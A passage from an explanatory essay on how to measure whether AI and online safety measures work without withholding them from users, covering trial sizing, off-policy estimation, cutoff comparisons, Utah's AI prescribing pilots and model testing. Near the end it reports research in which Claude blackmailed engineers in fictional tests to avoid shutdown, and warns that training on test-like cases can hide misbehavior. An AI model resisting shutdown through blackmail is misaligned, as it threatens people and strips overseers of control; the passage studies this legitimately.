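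n = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)²

Here s is how much the outcome varies from person to person, and σ reflects how far apart the two versions' averages are likely to be. Suppose a harm befalls 1 in 10,000 people and the versions typically differ by about 20%. The formula then gives roughly 140,000 people per group if the decision affects a million people, and 3.2 million per group if it affects 100 million. The power formula gives 3.5 million per group in both cases, which is impossible for an app with only a million users.

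With 140,000 people per group, the company would pick the better version only about 65% of the time. Feit and Berman accept such error rates because 65% is better than guessing and most mistakes happen when the two versions are nearly equal. But their formula maximizes profit, so it protects users only if the company includes harm to users in the calculation.

They also show that unequal groups make sense if a company expects one version to do better. This supports Pixel Envy's argument that TikTok kept the old feed for only 10% of users because it already expected the new one to be better.

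Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, criticizes the convention behind the 7.85. He sees no reason to accept a 20% chance of missing a treatment that works but only a 5% chance of adopting one that doesn't. For a safety measure, the convention often seems backward, since dropping a filter that works can be much worse than keeping a useless one.

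Manski would choose a trial's size by "regret", the chance of a wrong decision times the loss it causes. He applies this to a trial that compared removing melanoma patients' lymph nodes with monitoring them. The investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which is a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. By Manski's calculation, which also counts a side effect of the surgery, 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret that low, but the trial enrolled 1,939.

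London and colleagues would often want a larger trial, because they recommend higher power when a few experts are very confident in a new treatment, so that those experts can't dismiss a disappointing result as bad luck. A company choosing between two designs for its own product can reasonably run a smaller trial, but a trial meant to settle a public argument should be larger because it has to convince people who don't trust the company.

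### Looking at the results early

Large medical trials usually have an independent monitoring board that reviews interim results, which the investigators don't see, and can stop the trial. A company that withholds a safety measure needs a similar board whose members have no stake in growth targets and look at harm first.

The board can't stop the trial the first time a difference looks significant. If it checks five times during a trial of a measure that has no effect, and stops whenever the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of reporting a benefit or harm that doesn't exist. Boards therefore demand stronger evidence to stop early. One common rule requires a difference of at least three standard errors.

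That rule is safe, but it does little to spare people in the trial from harm. If the harm affects 1 in 10,000 and the measure truly cuts it by 20%, the board would expect about 177 harms without the measure and 141 with it halfway through the trial. At those counts, it would let the trial go on. It would stop only if chance had widened the gap to something like 186 against 132, which has about a 15% chance of happening. Stopping would then spare about 35 people in the second half.

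The company would also report a 29% reduction when the true reduction is 20%. Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overestimate the effect, since a trial is more likely to stop early when chance has inflated its results. The overestimate hardly matters for deciding whether to launch the measure, but another company that planned its own trial around a 29% reduction would enroll less than half as many people as it needed.

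A board can also stop a trial that has little chance of finding anything. London and colleagues suggest that boards be slow to do this if the measure has confident supporters, who will otherwise say the trial ended too soon.

This is a particular problem for technology companies, because their staff can often watch an A/B test's results on a dashboard all day. Some testing platforms use statistical methods that allow for constant checking. But staff still have to choose which outcomes to watch, and if the dashboard shows only clicks and daily users, they won't see from it that users are getting hurt and the test should stop.

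### Babies and an urn

Some trials change the odds of assignment as they go, so that more people get whichever option is doing better. The most famous example involved newborn babies whose lungs could not give their blood enough oxygen. Doctors at the University of Michigan were using a machine called ECMO, which draws blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it. They believed that at least 80% of the sickest babies died with conventional treatment and that most survived with ECMO. They did not want to keep giving each baby an equal chance of either treatment as the evidence accumulated.

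Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, in *Extracorporeal circulation in neonatal respiratory failure*, reported a trial that used a "play-the-winner" method. It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The doctors draw a ball, give the baby that treatment and put the ball back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other.

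The first baby got ECMO and lived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. By then three of the four balls were for ECMO, and the next eight draws were all ECMO, which had a 27% chance of happening (3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11 = 3/11). All eight babies lived, as did two more whom the doctors treated with ECMO after the planned trial ended. In total, all 11 babies who got ECMO lived, and the one who didn't died.

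Critics objected that the comparison depended on a single baby, who was the sickest in the trial. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes a second trial, which Ware ran with doctors at two Boston hospitals. They worried that ECMO might cause brain hemorrhages, but their own records showed that 11 of 13 similar babies had died with conventional treatment. So they assigned babies at random until four had died in either group, and planned to give every later baby the other treatment. Four of the 10 babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the 9 on ECMO did. The doctors then gave ECMO to 20 more babies, and 19 lived.

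Some of Ware's colleagues thought he should have kept assigning babies at random, to get a more reliable answer. He replied that after the first 19 babies there was at most about a 1% chance that ECMO was the worse treatment. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Donald Berry wrote that the earlier evidence was already good enough and that it was unethical to assign any of the babies to conventional treatment.

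The parents of the babies who got conventional treatment weren't told about the trial. The doctors asked for consent only from parents whose babies were randomly assigned to ECMO, because they didn't want to offer frightened people a treatment they might not get. Two review boards approved this design, but it left the control group in much the same position as users in a secret holdout.

Berry was right about which treatment was better. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 77% of babies in a later review of four trials survived with ECMO and 44% survived without it. But the records had exaggerated the difference. Based on the records, about 15% of babies in Boston would have been expected to survive on conventional treatment, but 60% did. Ware admits that his team had searched the records for groups with high death rates. If ECMO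 had been useless, the same records could have made it appear to save lives.

The argument over shifting the odds continues. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, quote one paper that advises researchers to "Just Say No". Supporters of shifting the odds like that fewer people in the trial get the worse treatment. Opponents reply that once the odds are uneven, the trial favors one treatment, so it can't be right to give anyone the other. Robertson and colleagues answer that clinical equipoise never required a 50–50 split of opinion. That is correct, but it is little comfort to the family of a baby who draws the one ball in eleven. Ware preferred a sudden switch partly because it avoids a long period in which an unlucky few get what looks like the worse treatment.

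Trends over time can also bias the results. If distress among students falls after exams, and by then most users have the new version, the new version will look better than it is. Analysts can correct for such trends, but doing so usually reduces the trial's statistical power.

Software companies shift the odds of assignment far more often than doctors do, and they can move a user to the better version during a test. They may gain little from this, since Feit and Berman found that a simple test of the right size, followed by a launch of the winner, does almost as well under a wide range of conditions. Automatic shifting is also dangerous if the company picks the wrong outcome to optimize. If TikTok's safer feed really did reduce use, a system that moved people toward whichever feed they used most would have steadily moved them back to the old one.

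### Too small to answer

An experiment on the shape of buttons shows the problem with running a very small trial to limit how many people could be hurt.

In 2023, three marketing researchers reported that rounding the corners of elements on a web page raised the click rate by 55% in a test of 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, doubted this because such changes rarely make more than a 2% or 3% difference. They repeated the test on three large websites. Before any results were in, they asked people experienced in A/B testing to guess the effect, and the highest of 87 guesses was 8.2%.

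| Test | People or visits | Increase in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 919 visits | 55% |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 0.16% |
| Obs-BYGG, a Norwegian hardware chain | 2.3 million users | 0.29% |
| Obs, a Norwegian hypermarket chain | 2.0 million users | 0.73% |

None of the three new results was statistically significant, and together they gave an estimate of 0.21%.

The original researchers could have got 55% honestly. With 919 visits, chance differences are so large that only an increase of roughly half could count as significant. If the true effect was small, any significant result would greatly exaggerate it, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that the test had a 3% chance of detecting a real increase of 2%, and would have needed more than 500,000 users per group to detect one reliably.

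A trial that is too small can lead a company to drop a safety measure that works. Suppose a measure cuts a 1-in-10,000 harm by 20%, and the company testing it enrolls only a tenth of the people it needs. The control group suffers about 7 extra harms instead of 71, but the trial has only a 14% chance of detecting the benefit. If it does, the estimated reduction will be about 40% or more. The other 86% of the time, the company finds "no significant difference". If it then drops the measure on an app with 100 million users, 2,000 more people a year come to harm.

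Doctors make this mistake too. Manski describes an early trial of a drug combination for severe COVID-19, in which 19 of the 99 patients given the drugs died, compared with 25 of the 100 who weren't given them. The researchers concluded that "no benefit was observed". A much larger British trial later found that the drugs didn't reduce deaths, but the first trial was far too small to show that.

Kohavi and colleagues quote other scientists who wrote that low power "has an ethical dimension" because unreliable research is wasteful. *Clinical trial size* (Haybittle, 1988) reports a similar complaint from cancer statisticians who met in 1987. Too many trials were too small to detect the improvements that doctors could realistically expect, even though small improvements in survival are worth having. The objection is stronger when participants go without a protection, because they have taken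 a risk for an answer that the trial was never likely to give.

Feit and Berman's small trials don't contradict this, because they inform a different decision. A company that keeps whichever version did better can learn something from weak evidence, but one that drops a safety measure unless the evidence for it is strong will usually drop it after a small trial. So a company with too few users should decide in advance to keep the measure unless the results suggest that it does harm. It could also agree with other companies to run the same trial and pool the results, which would divide the 71 extra harms among the companies without increasing the total.

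## Estimating effects with little or no withholding

Even a well-planned control group costs somebody something, so a company should first find out what it can learn without one. Its software makes millions of decisions a day and keeps records of them. Sometimes those records are enough to work out what would have happened if the software had decided differently. Off-policy estimation means using records made under one decision rule to estimate what another rule would have led to. ("Policy" is the field's word for a decision rule.)

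### Reweighting the records

Suppose a chatbot shows a warning in conversations that look borderline. The company isn't sure the warning helps, so the software shows it with probability 0.9 and leaves it out otherwise. After 10,000 such conversations, 90 of the 9,000 with a warning have ended badly, and so have 14 of the 1,000 without one. (The numbers are invented, and "badly" could mean that the user later reports having followed dangerous advice.) The company wants to know what would have happened if it had warned everyone, or no one. The standard formula is:

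V = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · y

- **n** is the number of recorded cases, here 10,000, and **Σ** means adding up over all of them.
- **x** is what the software knew about a case when it decided, such as the topic and the time of day.
- **a** is what the software did, which here was to warn or not to warn.
- **y** is the outcome, 1 if the conversation ended badly and 0 if it didn't.
- **μ(a|x)** is the probability that the rule in force would do a in a case like x. This is the recording rule.
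- **π(a|x)** is the probability that the rule the company is asking about would do the same thing.
- **V** is the estimated average outcome under that other rule.

The fraction is the weight given to each case. If an action was rare under the recording rule but would be common under the other rule, each recorded case of that action counts as many cases. Statisticians call the probability μ a propensity, and the method inverse propensity weighting.

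A rule that always warns has π = 1 for the warned conversations and π = 0 for the rest, so each of the 90 bad endings after a warning counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The total is 100 in 10,000, or 1.0%. For a rule that never warns, each of the 14 bad endings without a warning counts as 1/0.1, or 10, and the total is 140 in 10,000, or 1.4%.

The warning seems to prevent more than a quarter of the bad endings. But the standard error of the 0.4-point difference is also about 0.4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from preventing 12 bad endings per 1,000 conversations to causing 4. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small unwarned group. If 10 conversations in that group had ended badly instead of 14, the warning would have appeared to have no effect.

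So far, an ordinary A/B test would have given the same answer. The formula is more useful when the company asks about a rule it has never used, such as warning people only at night. Suppose 63 of the 90 bad endings with a warning happened at night, and 4 of the 14 without one happened during the day. The estimated rate of bad endings under the new rule is (63/0.9 + 4/0.1)/10,000, or 1.1%. The company can assess dozens of rules this way from one set of records, though each estimate will be rough, and if it assesses hundreds, some will look good by chance.

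A "doubly robust" estimate adds a model that predicts how each case would turn out. The company first uses the model to predict the average outcome under the new rule, then corrects the prediction by the model's errors on the recorded cases, weighted as before:

V = (1/n) Σ { q(x,π) + [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · [y − q(x,a)] }

Here q(x,a) is the predicted chance that case x ends badly if the software does a, and q(x,π) is the predicted chance under the new rule. Suppose the model predicts 120 bad endings if nobody in the 10,000 conversations gets a warning. It predicts 13 among the 1,000 that went without one, slightly more than their proportional share of 12, because that group happened to include a few more risky conversations. The true number was 14, so the model was short by 1, which scales up to 10 across all 10,000 conversations. The estimate is therefore 120 + 10 = 130 bad endings, or 1.3%.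 This is a little lower than before because the calculation adjusts for the extra risky conversations in that group.

The name reflects that the estimate needs only the recorded probabilities or the model to be correct, not both. If the probabilities are correct, the correction cancels the model's mistakes on average. If the model is correct, its errors average out to zero, so wrong weights do not bias the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased.

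### Where the rule never varies

These methods all require overlap, meaning that for every kind of case, each option had some chance of being chosen in the recorded data. Where the software always warns, μ for not warning is zero, and weighting can't help because the data contain no cases without a warning.

This problem doesn't show up in the formula's output. Suppose the company adds 1,000 conversations in which users described a plan to hurt themselves, and the software warned every one of them. The formula's estimate for never warning gives all 1,000 a weight of zero but still counts them in n, so it falls from 1.4% to 140/11,000, or about 1.3%. Adding the most dangerous conversations therefore makes never warning look safer. A prediction model can estimate what would have happened in these conversations without a warning, but only by extrapolating from milder cases.

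The recorded probabilities also have to match the probabilities actually used. If staff sometimes switch the warning off by hand for people who seem calm, and nobody records why, the estimate is confounded again.

Off-policy estimation therefore reduces the ethical problem but doesn't remove it. In the example, one borderline conversation in ten went without the warning, which amounts to a 10% holdout. To detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points reliably, the company would need about 73,000 conversations. Some 7,300 of them would have no warning, and about 29 more would end badly than if all had been warned. But the company can randomize the warning only in cases where its experts disagree, keep it on for everyone in obvious danger, and use the same unwarned conversations to evaluate many rules.

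Some variation may already exist because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. Of two people who write nearly the same thing, one may get a hotline number and the other may not, without anyone withholding it on purpose. The company could rerun each conversation 100 times to estimate how often the model gives the number, and use that as μ. But replies with a number probably also differ in tone from those without one, so the comparison would be between whole replies. If the company finds that its chatbot omits the number where it plainly belongs, it should fix that before studying it further.

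### How much chance to build in

If the company varies its decisions, it has to choose how often to take each option. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out which rules for making that choice give the most accurate estimates. They describe a tradeoff in recommendations, such as the playlist on a music app's home page. Showing people mostly the items they are likely to enjoy gives steadier estimates, but the records then contain little about other items a future rule might choose.

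In one simulation, the app had 10,000 items, and the rule under study chose among the best ten. A rule for collecting data that picked among the ten items with the highest predicted appeal did as well with 1,000 observations as one that picked uniformly at random did with 100,000. That makes sense because 1,000 random picks would land on one of the best ten only about once.

Douglas and colleagues show that giving every option an equal chance best protects the company against a very wrong estimate when it knows nothing about the outcomes or the rules it will later want to assess. If it knows both, it should make each option's probability proportional to the product of how often the rule under study would choose that option and the square root of the option's success rate. This suits a music app, because the company learns fastest by playing people more of what they like.

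For safety measures, the outcome being measured is harm, so the same formula assigns more people to the more harmful option. For studying a rule that warns half the time, the most precise recording rule would leave out the warning in about 54% of conversations, compared with 50% under equal chances. A company that cares about its users has to cap the share of conversations without the warning first, then get what precision it can within that limit.

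A new filter raises a different problem, because the old records contain no cases of its use. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with simulated movie recommendations. Existing methods that encouraged the system to try new movies could perform much worse than the system they were meant to improve. When the researchers required the new rule to be at least 95% as good as the old one with high probability, the rule nearly always met this requirement but hardly tried any new movies. Their solution was to update the rule a few times and loosen the requirement as good results built up.

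That is a sensible way to introduce something untested. But "safe" here means that, on average, viewers liked the recommendations about as much as before. A safety measure could pass such a test while badly hurting a few people, so the company would need a separate limit on serious harm.

### Either side of a cutoff

Many moderation systems give each comment a score and always act if the score is above a cutoff. Comments with the same score are all treated the same way, so there is no overlap. Regression discontinuity instead compares cases just above and just below the cutoff at which a measure switches on. If the cutoff is 0.9, the software acts on a comment that scores 0.901 but not on one that scores 0.899, although the two are probably much alike.

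Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this method to study Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Their study covered 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults posted in the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules. Above one cutoff, the software hid the comment from people unless they had changed a setting to show all comments. Above a higher cutoff, it deleted the comment and warned the author. The researchers looked at comments within 0.05 of each cutoff and gave more weight to the closest ones.

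The cutoffs weren't strict, because users could report a low-scoring comment and other systems could spare a high-scoring one. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later violations at the cutoff by the change in the deletion rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of comments just below the cutoff and 80% of those just above it are deleted. Suppose also that commenters just below the cutoff later break the rules 0.26 times on average, and those just above it 0.20 times. Crossing the cutoff raises the deletion rate by 60 percentage points, so the effect of a deletion is −0.06/0.6, or 0.1 fewer violations.

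Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking. Among threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, those just below the cutoff for deletion had about 1.5 later removals (comments that Facebook went on to hide or delete), and deletion prevented about 0.95 of these. This was partly because people said less, as the threads also got 13 fewer comments than the usual 28 or so. The pattern among people whose comments were deleted is more convincing. In the week after a first deletion, they posted less and had 0.12 fewer comments removed than the typical 0.23. Over four weeks, their posting largely recovered, but they still broke the rules less often.

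The estimated effects of hiding comments on later behavior were small, and none was statistically significant. With almost 870,000 short threads, the researchers could rule out any effect larger than about 0.14 removals per thread. This is fairly good evidence that hiding a borderline comment doesn't change what people write next, though it can still protect the people who would have read it. The effect of deletion in longer threads wasn't significant either, but the data were consistent with anything from 3 fewer removals to nearly 8 more, so we can conclude almost nothing from them.

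The study also compares deleting a comment with hiding it, not with doing nothing, because comments just below the deletion cutoff were already hidden. Deletion came with a warning to the author, and repeat offenders lost the right to post for a day. The study can't separate the effect of removing the comment from the effect of the warning.

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, applied the method to a system that flags suspicious edits for Wikipedia's volunteers, who decide whether to undo them. They point out that the method supports causal claims "without subjecting users to intervention without consent". That is true in the sense that the study didn't change whose edits were flagged. Editors hadn't agreed to the flags, but the system would have flagged their edits without the study.

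The system has several cutoffs, so the study can show how much the effect depends on where you look. These are the approximate figures for the English edition:

| Flag | Undone just below the cutoff | Undone just above it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 6% | 17% | 12 points |
| Likely damaging | 25% | 47% | 22 points |
| Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% | 7 points |

A researcher who had only the last row would have concluded that flags make little difference. TeBlunthuis and colleagues trust that row least because, on some editions of Wikipedia, bots automatically undo edits that score above the same cutoff. This violates the method's assumption that nothing else changes at the cutoff. The method can also fail if people learn where the cutoff is and write threats that score just below it. Wikipedia editors were unlikely to manage that, but paid spammers might.

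Both studies apply only to borderline cases. Facebook almost always deletes an explicit death threat with a score of 0.99, and there is no similar threat with a low score to compare it with. Borderline cases are the right ones to study when a company is deciding whether to move its cutoff slightly. They are less useful for deciding whether to have the filter at all, because most of its benefit probably lies in cases that the method can't reach.

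A company could learn more by combining the two approaches: acting on everything that scores above 0.95, leaving everything below 0.85 alone, and choosing at random in between. This would give it both acted-on and untouched cases throughout the middle band, while leaving only cases with uncertain scores to chance. But an uncertain score doesn't always mean a small risk. If half the messages scoring 0.9 are real threats, half of those left up are real too, and the people they target never agreed to the randomization.

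### Launching in stages

A company can also give the measure to everyone, but not all at once. While some regions wait, they show what would have happened without it. Suppose reports of distress in the first region fall from 2.0% to 1.5% after the launch, while in a region that is still waiting they fall from 2.4% to 2.2%. The filter gets credit for the difference between the two falls, 0.3 points. (These numbers are invented too.)

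The calculation assumes that both regions would have changed by the same amount without the filter. That assumption fails if the company starts where distress has just spiked, because spikes usually fade by themselves. Choosing the order at random makes this bias much less likely, provided there are dozens of regions rather than two. If no region is still waiting for the filter, the company can only compare distress before and after the filter was introduced. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried a before-and-after comparison for Wikipedia's flags, but couldn't measure the effect because the rate at which volunteers undid edits varied too much over time. They recommend planned field experiments, organized with the communities concerned.

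Staging also works badly for slow effects. If the last region gets the filter after three months, the company can't find out whether a year with the filter leaves people less lonely, because by then everyone has it.

In a staged launch, the last regions go without the filter until their turn comes. That is easy to defend if they would have waited anyway, because the filter needs translating or because engineers want to catch crashes before they affect everyone. If the company could switch the filter on everywhere immediately, the staged launch is a temporary holdout.

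### Random places in a queue

When a measure is scarce, as human review often is, some cases have to wait. Choosing them purely by lottery would pass over urgent cases that staff could have reached. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise and illustrates it with data from a housing program in a large American county.

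The company randomly assigns each applicant to a higher- or lower-priority queue, with odds that depend on need. It could put the most urgent conversations in the higher-priority queue 90% of the time and the less urgent ones 30% of the time. Staff then work through the higher-priority queue in order of arrival before starting on the lower-priority one.

The simple analysis compares people who got help with similar people who didn't. It assumes that, after accounting for what the records capture, people's arrival times are unrelated to how they would have fared. This is hard to believe for a crisis service. More people may write in at three in the morning, when they are in worse shape and few staff are on duty. Unreviewed conversations would then end worse even if review did no good.

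Lee and colleagues compare people by the queue they were put in, which was random, instead of by whether they got help. The result applies only to people whose queue determined whether they got help. On a quiet afternoon, staff reach everyone in both queues, so those conversations provide no information about the effect of review.

Lee and colleagues also assume that the outcome depends on whether people eventually get help, not on how long they wait. That may be tolerable for some services, but it is a serious assumption here, because for someone who is suicidal tonight, a reply tomorrow morning is a different treatment from a reply in ten minutes. A company would therefore have to define the treatment as being reached within the hour and count any later reply as a failure to reach the person.

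### Inviting people to switch it on

If a measure is optional, the company can leave it available to everyone and randomly choose whom to invite to use it, which is called a randomized encouragement design. Suppose 40% of invited users turn on a filter, compared with 10% of the others. A month later, 4.7% of the invited group and 5.0% of the others are in serious distress, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. The invitation changed what 30% of people did, so the effect of the filter on those people is −0.3/0.3, or a drop of 1 percentage point. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used the same division for Facebook's imperfectly enforced cutoffs.

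This is the easiest of these designs to defend because nobody loses access to anything. However, only 30% of people switch the filter on because of the invitation, so the company needs about 11 times as many users (1/0.3²) as it would if it could decide who had the filter. The method also can't estimate the filter's effect on people who would have switched it on anyway or on those who ignore every invitation, and the second group may include the users the company worries about most.

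The main assumption is that the invitation affects people only by getting them to use the filter. An invitation that reads "Feeling overwhelmed? Try our new filter" might prompt someone to close the app and call a friend, and the benefit of that call would be counted as an effect of the filter. A blander invitation reduces this risk but persuades fewer people to use the filter.

### Filters that only watch

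Before switching on a new filter, the company can run it alongside the old one to record what it would block, without letting it block anything. The old filter stays on, so users keep the protection they had. Suppose the new filter flags 400 conversations that the old one let through, and reviewers judge 300 of them harmless. The company has learned that the new filter flags too many harmless conversations before it has blocked any of them. It has also found 100 people who may need help, so it must decide before the test begins how to respond to such cases.

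A silent run, in which the filter flags messages without blocking them, shows what the filter would block but not how blocking would affect users. Once the filter would have blocked a message, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer shows what would have happened with the filter on. If it would have blocked the third message, for example, the user might have rephrased the request, gone to another chatbot or called a hotline.

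The company can also keep the filter on and record the replies it blocks. This puts no users at risk and shows how much harmful text the filter keeps from them, but it doesn't show how many would have acted on it.

### Users who don't exist

A company can withhold every safety measure from a simulated user without hurting anyone. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play characters who each had one of five kinds of psychological vulnerability, including depression, psychosis and mania, and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting characters talked three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored how worrying the chatbots' replies were.

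Simulated users with psychosis or mania got the most worrying replies, and conversations got worse as they went on. Intervening early when a conversation was going wrong reduced the problem. A company could use a result like this to choose among safety measures, but wouldn't have found it with a test that sends one message and grades one reply.

The method assumes that simulated people behave like real ones and that the scores track real harm. Decent evidence supports part of the first assumption. Clinicians who rated 488 exchanges found 80% at least broadly plausible and only 1% clearly artificial. But an exchange can seem plausible even if no real patient would have answered that way after seeing a warning.

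The evidence on the scores is weaker. Their correlation with the clinicians' ratings was 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two clinicians who rated the same exchange agreed even less, at 0.41. The model's scores therefore match a clinician's ratings about as well as another clinician's would, but this mostly reflects how little clinicians agree on which replies are worrying.

The simulated users were also told to provoke failures, so the results can't show how often real conversations go wrong. And a simulated user never calls a hotline, sleeps badly or gives up on asking for help. Simulation can't settle experts' disagreement about whether a crisis banner makes people feel brushed off, because the simulated user's reaction is only a model's prediction of how a person would react. Simulation is best for ruling out bad versions before any real person sees them.

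### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults who had not seen a doctor. The system can choose only among preapproved creams and other topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. The safety measure is physician review of the prescriptions, which the state is withdrawing in stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample until the pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

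This is a cautious way to start. If the system makes gross mistakes, physicians will probably catch them while they are still checking everything, and few patients will be affected. The stages can also show how often physicians disagree with the system. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that number means little until we know how often two clinicians agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* tells companies in such pilots to publish the disagreement rate alongside a measured rate for pairs of humans, and to state which results triggered each new stage.

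The pilot can't show whether the physician's check protects anyone. Every patient at a given stage gets the same level of review, so the only possible comparison is between earlier and later patients, whose results may differ for other reasons. The first to sign up may be unusually keen on technology, skin changes with the seasons, and the company may update the software. Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, raised a related worry about an earlier Utah pilot: once people have accepted a system, its maker may be able to change it a great deal without the same scrutiny. TechTarget describes this as "scope creep."

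Reducing review in stages weakens the measurement as well as the protection. When physicians go from checking every prescription to checking a sample, they can find fewer mistakes even if the system is making more. The state can correct for this by comparing the share of checked prescriptions with mistakes at each stage, but only if physicians check a random sample and don't mostly pick cases that look odd.

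Rare harms will probably not show up. If 1 patient in 167 had a serious reaction, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. The pilot also cannot show whether patients are better off than they would have been without it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month, so some patients might otherwise have bought something at a drugstore or waited for their skin to clear.

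The earlier pilot shows the kind of evidence this design produces. It lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, with physicians checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's concern that there were no plans for an independent evaluation. After about three months, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state knew of no serious safety incidents. Physicians had disagreed with the system in some cases, none of which was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". But a physician was still authorizing every renewal, so these results came from a system with its safety measure fully on. The state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

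Utah could learn more from the acne pilot by randomizing part of the later stages. Physicians could approve a random half of the prescriptions in advance and review the rest the next day, and the company could ask all patients how their skin was a month later. Experts could reasonably doubt that advance approval of an acne cream makes much difference, so few people would have grounds to object. But a few hundred patients would not be enough. If 5% of patients had a bad reaction and advance approval cut that by a fifth, the state would need about 6,700 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. The randomization would therefore have to continue into the third stage, when the system may be treating thousands of people. Under the current plan, physicians will have stopped checking most of its work by then.

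## Which claims about AI safety need randomized evidence

Some questions about Utah's acne system don't require a trial. The state can test whether the system ever prescribes anything that isn't on the approved list by giving it thousands of made-up cases and reading the output. But this method can't show whether a physician's check prevents bad reactions, because that depends on what happens to patients.

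Other safety claims are about disasters that have never happened, and no trial can test these claims directly. A company could make all these kinds of claims about a single safety measure, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with biological weapons.

| Claim about the filter | What would test it | Who goes without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks 99% of dangerous requests | Sending requests to a private copy of the chatbot | Nobody |
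| It doesn't drive biology students to other chatbots | A randomized trial on users | The control group |
| It keeps beginners from learning dangerous lab skills | A randomized trial with volunteers and harmless tasks | Some of the volunteers, under supervision |
| It prevents attacks | Nothing, directly | – |

### Testing on copies

A company can test how a model behaves on copies that no user ever talks to. It can also put the same subject through the same situation twice, which is impossible with people. Medical trials need two groups because nobody can see how a patient would have done on the other drug. A company can train one copy of a model with a new safety measure and another without it, then give both the same thousand conversations. Apart from some randomness in how the models generate text, any difference in their responses comes from the training.

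Confounding is therefore not much of a problem, but the test may be too narrow. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. The model's rate of misbehavior on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

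Training on cases like the tests nearly eliminated misbehavior on those tests, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice worked as well on the original tests with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on an audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky, because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

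OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it trained a model partly on users' ratings and then used ratings to judge the result. A randomized trial on users wouldn't have helped Anthropic much, since few users put a chatbot in a position to blackmail anyone. Anthropic needed more varied tests, including some that looked nothing like the training.

### From good answers to better outcomes

A model can do well on every test and still not help the people who use it. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) reviews systems that seemed to match specialists at reading stored medical images. One system had looked better than doctors at diagnosing childhood cataracts, but in a randomized trial it was less accurate than senior consultants.

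Even an accurate system may not help. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that Genin and Grote discuss, an AI's advice helped inexperienced doctors substantially but experienced ones only slightly. When experienced doctors were confident in a diagnosis but changed it on the AI's advice, the new diagnosis tended to be wrong. Accuracy is also only a proxy for better health. A system that finds more small growths in the colon may prevent cancer, or it may lead to needless surgery. Similarly, a chatbot filter that blocks more messages about self-harm may protect people, or it may leave them with nobody to talk to.

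The case for a randomized trial is strongest for claims that a safety measure makes people less distressed or less dependent. The effects are probably modest, judging by the trials on warnings and on giving up AI. People who choose a measure also usually differ from those who don't, and those differences can easily hide a modest effect.

But random assignment only makes the groups alike at the start. Genin and Grote describe the John Henry effect, named after a railroad worker in folklore who worked himself to death trying to beat a steam drill. Doctors in a control group may try unusually hard if they know that researchers are comparing them with a machine. Similarly, moderators who know that a filter is off may read more carefully, which would make the filter look less useful than it is. The company can avoid this without misleading any users by not telling moderators which conversations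 have the filter.

### Testing one link in the chain

The company can't wait for attacks to happen before it finds out whether its weapons filter prevents them. For an attack to happen, someone has to want to carry it out, get useful advice, learn to act on it, obtain materials, and avoid being caught. But researchers can test some of these requirements separately.

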